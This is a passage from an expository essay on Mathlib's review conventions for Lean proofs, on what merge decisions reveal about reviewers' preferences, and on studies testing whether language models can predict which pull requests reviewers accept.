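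A new tactic can shorten many proofs at once. Pull request 4702 applied `gcongr` across the library, a tactic that proves an inequality by comparing the parts in which its two sides differ. In one step, `gcongr` replaced two lemmas that the proof had named, one about adding inequalities and one about multiplying them, along with the facts they needed.

The best improvements to a proof come from finding a different argument. Pull request 5602 included a proof that a map reaches every element of the algebra generated by a set $s$. The first version checked four cases: elements of $s$, scalars, sums and products. A reviewer asked whether there was really no good way to use the lemma `Algebra.adjoin_le`, which states that the generated algebra lies inside every algebra containing $s$. The elements the map reaches form an algebra containing $s$, so they include the whole generated algebra. The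 new proof took three lines. To suggest it, the reviewer had to know the lemma and suspect that it applied.

Reviewers also ask authors to break theorems into far more small lemmas than mathematicians do on paper, partly because nobody else can cite an inline claim and partly because a long proof often means the author has missed an existing lemma. A reviewer can propose a complete rewrite, point to lines that could be a separate lemma, or just ask whether the author has considered splitting the proof. The right amount of splitting probably depends on the subject, since *Lean Census* (2026) reports that areas of Mathlib differ by a factor of seventeen on inline claims.

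### Comments and docstrings

Proofs longer than about 50 lines should have comments that sketch the argument, although the statement of values ranks this below most other requests. The review guide's example of a well-commented proof is about the space of all compact metric spaces. Its comments explain the plan of describing each space by a finite table of rounded distances. There are only countably many such tables, so it is enough to show that two spaces with the same table are close together. This plan would be hard to recover from the code, most of which converts between different ways of numbering points.

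A docstring is a description that appears above a definition or theorem and in the online documentation. Mathlib's *Documentation style* requires one for every definition and major theorem. Docstrings should convey the mathematical meaning, and may "lie slightly" about the implementation to do so. The comment at the top of each file can include keywords for text searches.

A linter called `docBlame` finds definitions that have no docstring, but it can't check whether a docstring is accurate or readable, so reviewers have to. A linter also enforces a ban on empty lines inside proofs. Mathlib's *Library Style Guidelines* recommends a short comment instead, since even one sentence communicates more than a blank line, but the author still has to think of the sentence.

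### Automation and file placement

Many proofs use `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions using lemmas that contributors have tagged for it. For example, it replaces $a \cdot 1$ with $a$. Reviewers check that authors have tagged the right lemmas and no others, because a new tag can change what `simp` does in other proofs and cause problems there.

The tactic works best when everyone writes a fact the same way, so contributors try to agree on one standard form. For natural numbers, $n \neq 0$ and $0 < n$ are equivalent, and both are useful. The style guide recommends $n \neq 0$ in hypotheses and $0 < n$ in conclusions. Getting from $0 < n$ to $n \neq 0$ is very easy in Lean, while the reverse takes longer, so this convention gives users the easier hypothesis to check and the more convenient conclusion.

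Reviewers also consider which file a result belongs in. Pull request 5742 defined a norm on an algebraic construction called the unitization and included a proof that the unitization has more than one element. The proof doesn't involve norms, and Lean's `#find_home` command suggests an algebra file for it, where people can use it without loading the theory of norms.

Misplaced results are a problem because each file imports the files it depends on. A contributor who adds a theorem to the file that seems right may find that a helper lemma is missing and import another file to get it. If the reviewer is focused on something else, everyone who uses the first file then loads the second one too. This is how a basic file on normed spaces once came to depend on the theory of operator norms, which had to be undone later. Fewer imports reduce memory use and let Lean compile more files in parallel.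 Good placement also makes results easier to find.

### Automatic, written and unwritten rules

The community enforces these rules in different ways. The style guide limits lines to 100 characters and a linter checks the limit, so nobody needs to study past decisions to learn it. Where there is no written rule, past decisions are the main evidence of what reviewers want.

| Subject | A program checks | A guideline states | A reviewer judges |
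|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Repeated prefixes | Dictionary of symbols, order of hypotheses | Which of several suitable names is best |
| Proofs | Empty lines, tactics that do nothing | Comments in proofs of 50 or more lines | Where to split, whether a shorter proof is clearer, whether another argument is better |
| Docstrings | Every definition has one | Major theorems need one too | Which theorems are major, whether the text is accurate and clear |
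| `simp` | Tagged lemmas use the standard form | Which equivalent form is standard | Whether a tag will help |
| Files | Unused imports, links between unrelated areas | Consider splitting a file above 1,000 lines | Where a result belongs |

Each subject has entries in all three columns, so naming takes some judgment and proof style is partly governed by rules. Some written rules also leave most of the decision to the reviewer. The statement of values includes "not overgolfing", but only examples can show when a proof is too short. The style guide describes its contents as guidelines rather than rigid rules, so reviewers can make exceptions.

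Some rules are unwritten only because nobody has documented them yet. Murrills (2022), in *Docstring style?*, remembered seeing advice to use the present tense and not restate the type, but couldn't find it, and a reply suggested that the general style guide was probably the best available. Baanen and colleagues describe writing down informal policy as an outstanding debt of the community. As contributors document these rules, they move out of the last column, and linters eventually enforce some of them.

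Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure a similar division. They compared three models that predict people's choices. The first uses only checks that a program can run, the second adds criteria stated in words, and the third also learns directly from the texts and the choices people made. If the third predicts better than the second, people may share preferences that the stated criteria miss. In mathematics, that gap was 8% to 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. There is no reliable figure for Mathlib, because maintainers had merged 94% of the 7,956 usable pull requests and the third model was unstable with so few rejections. The second category, criteria stated in words, also includes anything that somebody could put into words, whether or not Mathlib's contributors have done so.

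### Old conventions in old code

The conventions change, so a merged pull request shows only what reviewers accepted at the time. The biggest change in naming came with the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Under Lean 3, contributors wrote every name in lower case with underscores between words. During the main porting effort, which began in late 2022, they switched to the present system, in which theorem names keep the underscores but types and properties have capitals. For example, `monoid_hom.to_one_hom_injective` became `MonoidHom.toOneHom_injective`, and `is_fraction_ring`, from the fraction field example, became `IsFractionRing`.

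Advice on proof style also changed because Lean became faster, not because anyone's idea of a good proof had changed. In Lean 3, contributors often gave `simp` an explicit list of lemmas to make it faster. Baanen and colleagues explain that this became much less necessary in Lean 4, which finds the relevant lemmas more efficiently. The style guide now advises against such lists when `simp` finishes a proof, unless the proof is very slow or fails without one. A long list hides the few lemmas that matter, and the proof breaks whenever someone renames a lemma in it.

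Documentation requirements became stricter earlier. Lewis (2019), in *documentation requirements*, invited comments on a proposal to require documentation for all future additions. Code from before then may lack a docstring only because nobody had asked for one.

The current library also mixes old and new conventions. Some older files still use Greek letters for all types, while newer ones use $G$ for a group and $R$ for a ring. When contributors rename a lemma, they keep the old name as a dated alias that gives a warning, and may delete the alias after six months. The old name then remains only in the library's history and in old discussions.

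### Is it only house style?

Some of the rules are only house style. Lean treats `$` and `<|` as the same operator, but contributors must write `<|`, partly for consistency and partly because it mirrors `|>`. Baanen and colleagues note that a detailed style guide helps settle arguments about formatting quickly. An automatic formatter would help more, but it is hard to build one for a language that lets users define their own notation. Such a formatter would remove many formatting comments from reviews without changing mathematicians' preferences.

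The naming rules are arbitrary too. Names would be just as easy to guess if everyone put the hypotheses first, but the library would be much harder to use if people didn't all follow the same rule. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes how its survey checked which parts of probability theory Mathlib covers. The first search was for plausible names such as `central_limit`, in both styles of capitalisation, and the second was for English names in the files' introductory comments. Any candidates were then read. The second search was necessary partly because nobody can derive a name like "Donsker" from a theorem's statement.

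Descriptive names help people who are reading a finished proof, because they see only the names of the lemmas it uses. From `add_lt_add_of_lt_of_le`, they can understand what the step does without looking it up. Names may matter less for searching now that a user can state a fact in Lean and ask the `exact?` tactic to look for it, but the user still has to get the statement right.

A proof isn't necessarily worse because it looks unlike Mathlib's. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares AI-written proofs with Mathlib's, but also compares each proof with a version of itself that has no intermediate claims. The second comparison depends much less on Mathlib's conventions. The revision of pull request 5602 also seems better by more than Mathlib's standards, because a mathematician writing on paper, with no linter or naming scheme, would probably still prefer the argument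 that doesn't need four cases.

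## What a merge decision reveals about preferences

If Mathlib's reviews are a record of preferences, we should be able to infer what reviewers value from their decisions. Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they want a machine to learn a person's preferences from their behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating everything the person does as a choice, which means working out what else they could have done and where it would have led. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so they presumably preferred that it stop where it was rather than finish what it was doing.

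A maintainer who opens a pull request can approve it, ask for changes, close it, or move on to another. The record shows what they did but not which alternatives they considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the alternatives may guess wrong and so misjudge what the person values.

### Four kinds of evidence

The decision to merge or close a pull request is the easiest evidence to collect. A merge shows that a maintainer found the final version good enough to look after, but not how much they liked it or what they would have preferred. A closure may not be a refusal, since authors can close their own pull requests. *MathlibPR* includes an audit of 30 randomly chosen pull requests that closed without a merge. In 20, someone had raised a technical concern, and in 16 the concern applied to the version in the dataset. The other ten may have had problems that nobody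 wrote down, or their authors may have lost interest. With a sample this small, the true share with a documented concern could be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

Comparing an early version with the accepted one shows what changed. If dozens of authors weaken a hypothesis during review and hardly any strengthen one, reviewers probably prefer weaker hypotheses. But a single revision often changes several things. If an author weakens a hypothesis, renames the theorem and adds a docstring, the reviewer may have insisted on the weaker hypothesis and not cared about the name, but comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal that.

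Review comments can separate these possibilities. The reviewer who asked about `Algebra.adjoin_le` on pull request 5602 identified both the part of the proof to change and what to try instead. What reviewers don't mention can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A person who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to, so the instruction can't mean that. Similarly, a reviewer who asks only for a new name probably has no objection to the hypotheses. Silence is weaker evidence than an explicit request, because the reviewer may have run out of time or be saving the hypotheses for the next round.

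Later refactoring shows what people thought of accepted code after they had used it. The first two versions of the fraction field were each good enough to merge and contributors replaced both, so their acceptance is weak evidence of which design mathematicians prefer. But some refactoring, like the change to ordered monoids, is for speed and doesn't mean that anyone has changed their mind about the mathematics.

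Code that nobody has refactored is also evidence of preferences. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and nobody has told it to avoid the vase. The vase is intact even though someone has been walking around the room, so that person probably took care not to break it. Their algorithm infers which preferences best explain the room's present state, given how a person with those preferences might have acted. By the same reasoning, a definition that has survived years of refactoring probably suits its users.

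Their simulated rooms also show where this reasoning fails. In one, the vase stands where the person had no reason to go, so its survival is no evidence of care, and the robot breaks it. A large library may likewise have many lemmas that are unchanged because nobody has read them since the merge. In another room, someone has put a battery into a toy train, and the algorithm can barely distinguish wanting the train to run from wanting fewer batteries. A library full of general theorems is similarly ambiguous, because its maintainers may value generality itself or the repair work it saves. Shah and colleagues also had to give the algorithm the rules by which each room changes, and such rules would be very hard to write for a library.

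### The preference model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is to suppose that each version $x$ has an unknown score $r(x)$, and that people usually prefer the version with the higher score:

$$P(\text{accepted version preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{accepted}) - r(\text{early})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the two versions have equal scores, the probability that the accepted one is preferred is 50%. If the accepted version is one point ahead, the probability is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. The score $r$ could be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of unnecessary hypotheses and the length of the proof. Fitting $r$ then means choosing the weights that make the observed preferences most probable.

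This is a special case of the formula that Jeon and colleagues use for all kinds of behaviour. When someone chooses from a set of options $C$, the probability that they choose $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(c)}$ gives the first formula.

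One could fit this model to the 3,687 pairs in *MathlibPR*, each of which has an early version that passed the build and the version that maintainers accepted. Doing so would mean assuming that somebody chose between the two. In practice, a reviewer reads the early version and asks for changes, and the author then writes the later version. The reviewer may have wanted something else and settled for what the author was willing to do.

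The model also has one score for all reviewers, subjects and years. The usual fitting method treats each pair as independent evidence, so if one reviewer asks the same author for the same change in twenty pull requests, it counts twenty independent preferences.

A more serious problem is that the accepted version wins every pair, because the dataset defines pairs that way. Anything that tends to increase during revision will therefore look like something reviewers want. If every revision made the code longer, a score equal to the code's length would always be higher for the accepted version. Each doubling of that score would make the data more probable, so there would be no best fit.

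The pairs also can't show which subjects reviewers value. If someone adds ten points to every version of every topology pull request, the differences within pairs stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Comparing subjects would require the merge rate for each, which depends on much more than what reviewers like.

### Three steps to a merge

Before a merge, a reviewer has to respond, the author has to see the revisions through, and a maintainer has to approve the result. The probability of a merge is the product of three others:

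$$P(\text{merge}) = P(\text{review}) \times P(\text{author persists} \mid \text{review}) \times P(\text{approval} \mid \text{both}).$$

Suppose two pull requests are equally good, but one is on a topic with many reviewers and the other on a topic with few. The figures below are invented and cover the first six months after submission.

| | Many reviewers | Few reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer responds | 95% | 60% |
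| The author persists | 90% | 70% |
| A maintainer approves | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 77% | 38% |

The long wait makes the second author more likely to give up, so the shortage of reviewers lowers two of the three probabilities. Reading the merge rates as scores would give a gap of 1.7 points, the difference in log-odds between 77% and 38%. In the preference model, that gap would mean that people prefer the first pull request 85% of the time, but maintainers who reach a decision approve both equally often.

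Mathlib's maintainers know that this can happen. Baanen and colleagues report using the topic labels to find areas where pull requests wait a long time and more reviewers might help. Their dashboard also uses each pull request's label history to calculate the total time it has been ready for review. Estimating the first probability would require this kind of data. GitHub's "last updated" date wouldn't be enough, because a comment from a bystander resets it.

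Studies of ordinary software suggest that the first two steps matter a lot. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,234 pull requests that a bot had marked as inactive in 19 popular projects. General discussions mostly showed missing replies, late feedback and unclear next steps, while comments on specific lines often concerned technical obstacles such as failing tests. Only 39.56% of the contributors submitted another pull request, so a stalled review can also affect whose work reviewers see later. Even a careful reader often can't tell which step failed. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Khatoonabadi and colleagues of 354 abandoned pull requests, in which most contributors left without explanation.

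In *Pull Request Decision Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) analyzed 3,347,937 pull requests from 11,230 projects. Project characteristics, including the number of open pull requests, accounted for only about 1% of the variance their model explained. This isn't evidence against a shortage of reviewers in one topic, which the study couldn't have detected because it included only closed pull requests and measured workload across whole projects. The time a pull request had been open was a much better predictor. It accounted for 43% of the explained variance when someone other than the author made the decision, and the longer a pull request had been open, the less likely it was to be merged.

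Estimating the first two probabilities and dividing them out would not isolate taste, because taste affects those steps too. A reviewer who finds a definition unpromising may leave it for somebody else, and an unenthusiastic first comment may persuade the author to give up. Jeon and colleagues make a related point about robots. When a person switches one off, their decision not to correct it is also informative. A reviewer's silence, though, might reflect either dislike or a busy month.

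### Other distortions

Reviewers can judge only what contributors choose to submit. Mathlib could have a lot of algebra because contributors enjoy formalising algebra, whatever reviewers think of it. A score for a subject with few submissions is mostly extrapolation.

Contributors learn the rules and follow them before review. Because a linter checks for missing docstrings, most new definitions have one from the first version that builds. The earlier and later versions in a pair then both have a docstring, so the fitted weight for docstrings will be close to zero, even though reviewers would refuse a definition without one. The better contributors know a rule, the less often it appears in revisions. The preference is still visible in the library itself, where nearly every definition has a docstring.

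Reviewers don't all want the same things. If half of them like short proofs and half like every step spelled out, a single score fitted to all their decisions could suggest that nobody cares about length. Fitting a separate score for each reviewer is difficult because reviewers mostly work in their own areas, where their habits are mixed with the conventions of the subject. Baanen and colleagues mention that having several knowledgeable maintainers in an area helps because they can discuss difficult decisions. An approval may therefore represent one person's view or a compromise among several.

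Some revisions have nothing to do with review. Baanen and colleagues note that changes elsewhere in the library can break code that is still under review. If someone renames a lemma while a pull request is waiting, its author has to use the new name, so the early and merged versions differ. Longer waits leave more time for such changes, so these revisions are probably most common where reviewers are scarce. A study can exclude them by adapting the early version to the newer library before comparing it with the merged one, or by counting only edits that respond to a comment.

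### The author's identity

Decisions may also depend on who submitted the code. Zhang and colleagues found that characteristics of the people involved accounted for 52% of the variance their model explained, and characteristics of the pull request for 46%. The largest single factor, at 31%, was whether the submitter also made the final decision, so the 52% is weaker evidence of favouritism than it may seem. Pull requests decided by their own submitters were less likely to be merged, perhaps because submitters withdrew their work after reading the comments. Being a core member of the project raised the odds of a merge by 29% per standard deviation in the main model, but by only 2%, which was not statistically significant, among pull requests that somebody else decided.

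Other studies found a stronger association between familiarity and merging. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, the odds of a merge were about five times higher for members and owners, and 3.7 times higher for contributors, after adjusting for other factors. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) also found an association with familiarity in the nf-core project after adjustment. Neither result shows that reviewers favour people they know, since experienced contributors may write better pull requests.

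Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, controlled for some of this difference in skill. They studied 464 open-source security projects and looked at pull requests from people whose main work was in a different community. Projects accepted these 20.8 percentage points less often than pull requests from their own community. After the researchers adjusted for how often each author's pull requests were merged and how often each project merged them, an author who already had permission to change a project's code had 2.3 times the odds of a merge there, and the merge took 66% less time. Experience in many other communities made no difference. But people often get this permission after learning a project's conventions, so part of the advantage may come from submissions that fit better.

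Skill is a less convincing explanation for some other differences. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) describes an earlier study of GitHub in which women from outside a project had a 10.2% lower acceptance rate when their profiles revealed their gender than when their profiles did not. There was almost no difference for insiders. Rahman and colleagues summarise other work that found higher acceptance for contributors from the same region as the maintainers, or perceived to be of the same race.

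These studies all cover ordinary software. The effects could be smaller in Mathlib, because the kernel has already checked the proof and reviewers don't have to trust a stranger's work on that point. They still have to judge the design, and may guess from experience whether an author will respond to comments. Anyone fitting $r$ to Mathlib's decisions should at least test whether it works as well for newcomers as for regular contributors.

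### How much information the labels carry

Even without these distortions, there is a limit to what anyone could learn from the decisions alone. A yes-or-no label carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more common. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are positive, the average is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

*MathlibPR* has 15,895 labelled snapshots, of which 11,409, or 71.8%, are merge-ready. At that ratio, each label carries at most about 0.86 bits of information. The full set therefore carries at most about 13,600 bits, or 1,700 bytes, the size of 17 lines of Mathlib code at the maximum length of 100 characters.

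Some labels depend on whether a reviewer was available, so only part of the information in the labels is about taste. There are also fewer decisions than labels, because the snapshots come from 12,063 pull requests. Maintainers merged all but 654 of these, or about 95%, so each decision carries at most 0.30 bits on average, for a total of about 3,700. The pairs of early and accepted versions carry at most one bit each, or 3,687 bits in total, and only if the order of the versions is hidden.

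In principle, 13,600 bits could specify a thousand weights at about 13 bits each. That is too few to determine a model with millions of parameters, so most of such a model's information about mathematics and code would have to come from other sources.

A single comment can carry much more information than a label. The reviewer of pull request 5602 named one lemma, and identifying one of Mathlib's 237,115 hand-written theorems takes almost 18 bits if all are equally likely, as many bits as 21 labels carry. Naming the lemma conveyed less than that because only a few lemmas could have been relevant, but the comment also identified which part of the proof to change. Some pull requests attract many comments. A dashboard screenshot in Baanen and colleagues' paper shows 146 on a proposal about free monads, a construction from functional programming.

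Accepted text can carry more information about preferences than labels for a similar reason. A choice between two versions gives at most one bit, while a choice among $N$ gives up to $\log_2 N$, and most theorems and proofs can be written correctly in very many ways. In a simple grid world, Jeon and colleagues show that watching a person demonstrate a whole path rules out more possible preferences than asking them to compare two paths. An accepted file is a demonstration of this kind. If each of Mathlib's 2 million lines carried a tenth of a bit about preferences, the total would be 200,000 bits, about fifteen times the limit for the labels.

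Much of the merged text doesn't reflect a preference, because the mathematics or Lean's syntax leaves no alternative. Even where there were alternatives, the author may have submitted the first proof that compiled, and the reviewer may not have thought about it further. Review comments show where somebody did consider another version.

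## Whether language models can predict what reviewers accept

If Mathlib's reviewers share preferences, anyone who has learned those preferences should be able to predict whether maintainers will merge code that compiles. Two studies tested language models on this in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *MathlibPR* found that models and coding agents struggle to tell merge-ready code from code that merely builds. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) found that all six models tested recovered the reviewers' preferences well above chance.

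### How MathlibPR labels a version

Mathlib's reviewers rarely use GitHub's feature for formally requesting changes. Spangher and colleagues found no such request on 99.4% of merged pull requests. MathlibPR therefore had to infer from the commits which versions had fallen short. It started with the 33,444 pull requests that had closed by 5 April 2026 and kept the 12,063 that changed Lean code and met its other conditions, such as having usable build records.

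A snapshot counts as merge-ready if maintainers merged it. The first version of a pull request to pass the build counts as not merge-ready if its author revised it before the merge. The last version of a pull request that closed without a merge also counts as not merge-ready if it passed the build. Of the dataset's 15,895 snapshots, 4,486 are not merge-ready. Of these, 3,687 are early versions of merged pull requests and 799 are from pull requests that never merged.

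"Not merge-ready" can mean very little here, because authors make some revisions for reasons unrelated to review. The first version that builds may even be a draft that its author had not yet asked anyone to review.

The researchers gave each model its evidence in three stages:

1. The changed lines, the surrounding files, extracts from the files they import, and short digests of Mathlib's guides to naming, style and documentation.
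2. All of this plus the output of linters and other automatic checks.
3. All of this plus the pull request's title and description.

The models' input never included review comments. Each model had to return a verdict ("merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain"), a merge-readiness score between 0 and 1, and ratings on eight aspects of the code, all in a fixed machine-readable format.

The study tested four open models on the whole dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-8B are general reasoning models, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B specialise in writing Lean proofs. The study also tested two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents could search a read-only copy of the library, but not the web or the project's history, where they might have found the outcome. To save money, each agent was tested on only 500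 snapshots of each kind per stage. Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", so its results probably understate what GPT-5.4 can do.

### Reading the scores

These are the results at the third stage, in percent:

| System | AUROC | Recall, merge-ready | Recall, not merge-ready | Balanced accuracy | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 52.4 | 69.8 | 2.3 | 36.0 | 92.9 |
| Qwen | 48.4 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 97.0 |
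| Goedel | 53.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimina | 51.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Codex | 61.3 | 92.0 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 99.9 |
| Claude Code | 66.2 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 56.2 |

Recall is the share of snapshots with a given label that the system labelled correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls. Guessing at random between the two verdicts would give 50% on average. But the researchers counted "uncertain" and invalid answers as errors, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a system did worse than guessing. Kimina scored 4.5% mostly because it returned Lean code instead of a review, and Goedel usually wrote an essay. Many of Claude Code's answers were invalid because it exceeded the limit of 300 seconds per snapshot.

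The published percentages also show how often each system was right when it did commit itself. At the third stage Claude Code gave a definite verdict on about 389 of its 1,000 snapshots and was right on 250 of them, or 64%. Codex gave 958 definite verdicts and was right on 520, or 54%. So Codex has twice Claude Code's balanced accuracy, but Claude Code's verdicts were more reliable. (Claude Code may have had an easier set, if the snapshots it finished in time were the simpler ones.)

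Most systems approved too many versions. Codex labeled 92% of the accepted versions merge-ready, but also about 83% of the others. The figures for DeepSeek were 70% and 67%. Qwen approved 48% of both kinds, so its approval didn't help predict which versions reviewers accepted.

AUROC is calculated from a system's scores rather than its verdicts, so it doesn't depend on the system's threshold for calling a snapshot merge-ready. It is the probability that a randomly chosen merge-ready snapshot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that isn't merge-ready, and 50% is chance. The open models were at chance by the third stage. Codex scored between 59% and 63% across the three stages and Claude Code between 66% and 69%, although these figures leave out invalid answers. Both agents did best at the first stage, when they had the least evidence.

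The agents could therefore rank code slightly better than chance, even though Codex approved nearly everything. A better cutoff wouldn't have helped Codex much. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 61.3% allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 58%.

### Two versions of one pull request

Unrelated pull requests differ in subject and size as well as code quality. MathlibPR removes most of those other differences by comparing early and accepted versions of a pull request, in 3,687 pairs. A model scored each version separately, and the researchers counted how often the accepted one scored higher, with ties counting as half.

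At the third stage, DeepSeek ranked 51.1% of its 3,101 usable pairs correctly, and Qwen ranked 49.1% of its 3,479 correctly. Goedel and Kimina each gave valid answers on only about 100 pairs. The agents' smaller samples contained fewer than 15 pairs per stage, so the study has no useful result for them on this test. This matters when comparing the study with ProofJudge.

At the first stage, DeepSeek preferred the accepted version in only 38.0% of 3,563 pairs, and Goedel in only 28.4% of 610. These rates are too far below 50% to be chance, so something in the evidence made accepted code look worse to these models. Perhaps revision adds material, which gives a model more to criticise. The reversal could also come from how the researchers recovered the two versions. The paper doesn't explain it, and it disappears at the second stage, when the models also see the output of the automatic checks.

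### Right verdicts for other reasons

The researchers manually checked 12 correct verdicts of "not merge-ready", three each from Codex, Claude Code, DeepSeek and Goedel, against what reviewers had written and what the author then changed. Codex identified the documented concern in two cases and partly in the third. Claude Code partly identified it in all three. The six explanations from DeepSeek and Goedel were either unrelated to the reviewers' concerns or unsupported by them. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can reach a correct verdict by luck.

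When DeepSeek and Qwen answered "uncertain", they mentioned documentation in 76% and 83% of cases, and file placement in less than 1%. A missing docstring is visible in the changed lines, while judging placement requires knowing the rest of the library. Codex and Claude Code, which could look at the rest of the library, mentioned naming, imports and local structure much more often.

The researchers audited unmerged pull requests and found that the evidence given to the models supported 15 of the 16 documented concerns that applied to the snapshots. Dropping every unmerged pull request from the benchmark changed AUROC and balanced accuracy by less than one point, so abandoned work doesn't explain the poor results.

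### ProofJudge

Caldwell's test uses single declarations, such as one theorem with its proof. Caldwell had the model claude-sonnet-5 go through past pull requests and pick declarations whose first and last versions differed significantly. The selection excluded differences that were only linting changes or that involved a new declaration. It produced 123 pairs of versions for tuning the scoring instructions and 218 for the test. Each test pair came from a different pull request.

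A judge is a language model with these instructions. It rates a declaration from 1 to 10 on five dimensions: use of the existing library, use of automation, clear structure, quality of the statement, and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. A program combines the weighted ratings into one score. The judge can make up to 20 tool calls to search the library at the relevant commit. It scores each version separately and isn't told that there is another. It counts as agreeing with the reviewers if the accepted version scores higher. Caldwell ran every judge three times.

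| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.39 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.19 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.14 |
| inkling-small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.13 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.14 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.03 |

Pull request 11640 shows how searching the library can help a judge. It contained a proof that if $f : X \to Y$ is a closed map, meaning that it sends closed sets to closed sets, then its restriction $f^{-1}(s) \to s$ is also closed for any subset $s$ of $Y$. A closed subset of $f^{-1}(s)$ has the form $C \cap f^{-1}(s)$ for some closed $C$, and its image is $f(C) \cap s$, which is closed in $s$. The contributor had proved this from scratch, but the library already had the result. The merged proof is just `H.restrictPreimage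 s`, where `H` is the proof that $f$ is closed.

When scoring the first version, the judge searched the library, found the existing lemma, quoted its signature and marked the proof down for not using it. All six judges scored the first version lower in every run. Caldwell points out that a linter or a text pattern could not have caught the missed lemma. Lean's `exact?` tactic probably could have, so the example is better evidence of useful reviewing than of taste.

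The judges are also noisy. When Caldwell ran the same judge again on the same declarations, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts flipped. A judge that agreed with the reviewers at random 63.5% of the time would give different verdicts in two runs on $2 \times 0.635 \times 0.365$, or 46%, of the pairs, and the noisiest judge is close to that. In one experiment with an altered judge, one run gave a p-value of 0.34 and another gave 0.006, so a researcher who ran it only once could have reported either conclusion.

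### Why the two studies differ

| | MathlibPR | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this version ready to merge? | Does the accepted version score higher? |
| Material | A whole pull request, with the changes cut off after 24,000 characters | One declaration |
| Pairs | All early versions that built and were later revised | Differences that a model considered significant |
| Models tested on pairs | Four open models without search | Six mostly newer models with search |

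Judging whether code is ready is harder for a model than scoring one version above another, because it requires an estimate of how high Mathlib's standard is, while scoring requires only detecting an improvement.

But the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. AUROC and ProofJudge's agreement rate both measure how often accepted code outscores code that reviewers hadn't accepted. MathlibPR's agents scored 59% to 69%, and ProofJudge's judges scored 64% to 81%. A high AUROC is probably harder to reach, since one contributor's first draft can be better than another's final version.

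The open models' failure on MathlibPR's pairs still needs explaining, since the researchers used nearly the same scoring procedure as Caldwell. The choice of pairs must explain some of it. Suppose a model ranks 70% of clear pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. If a third of the pairs are clear, it will get 57% overall. It would get DeepSeek's 51% only if about one pair in twenty were clear. That seems too few for a library whose reviewers regularly ask for new proofs and weaker hypotheses, so the models in the earlier study were probably also worse judges.

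Size doesn't seem to explain why Muse-glimmer-30b did better. Judging by its name, it has about 30 billion parameters, which makes it comparable in size to the DeepSeek and Goedel models that MathlibPR tested. It may have done better because of newer training, the ability to search, shorter inputs or easier pairs, but the published results can't separate these explanations. Running the same judge on filtered and unfiltered pairs, with and without search, would separate them.

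The selection also favours one judge, Claude-sonnet-5, which chose the pairs and then got the highest score. If it chose differences that it found easy to recognise, its 80.8% is too high. This can't explain the whole result, because the other five judges also beat chance, though they may have benefited from the same obvious differences.

### Merged or closed

In October 2026 Spangher and colleagues reported a third attempt, in which a model had to predict whether a pull request would merge or close. They did more to remove irrelevant clues than the other two studies had. They dropped 504 of the 985 closed pull requests in their sample because these had closed without review, for reasons such as merge conflicts or unfinished work. They also restricted the data to new features submitted since 2025 and deleted contributors' names, which had been among the most predictive words in the text.

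The language model judge, which applied criteria stated in words, had an AUROC of about 48%, no better than chance. Features that a program can check reached 63.5%, and adding a detailed profile of the tactics in the proofs raised this to 68.0%. The profile helped because particular tactics were associated with acceptance or rejection, while the overall share of automation did not predict either. The best predictor reached 73.6%, but this figure is uncertain because only about 450 closed pull requests were left in the data.

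Predicting from the size of a pull request alone gave 61.8%, about the same as Codex's AUROC on MathlibPR. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show why a simple baseline is useful. Caldwell compares the judges only with random guessing, which would score 50%. If revised proofs are usually shorter, as in pull request 11640, always choosing the shorter proof might also do quite well.

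### Checking a stated request

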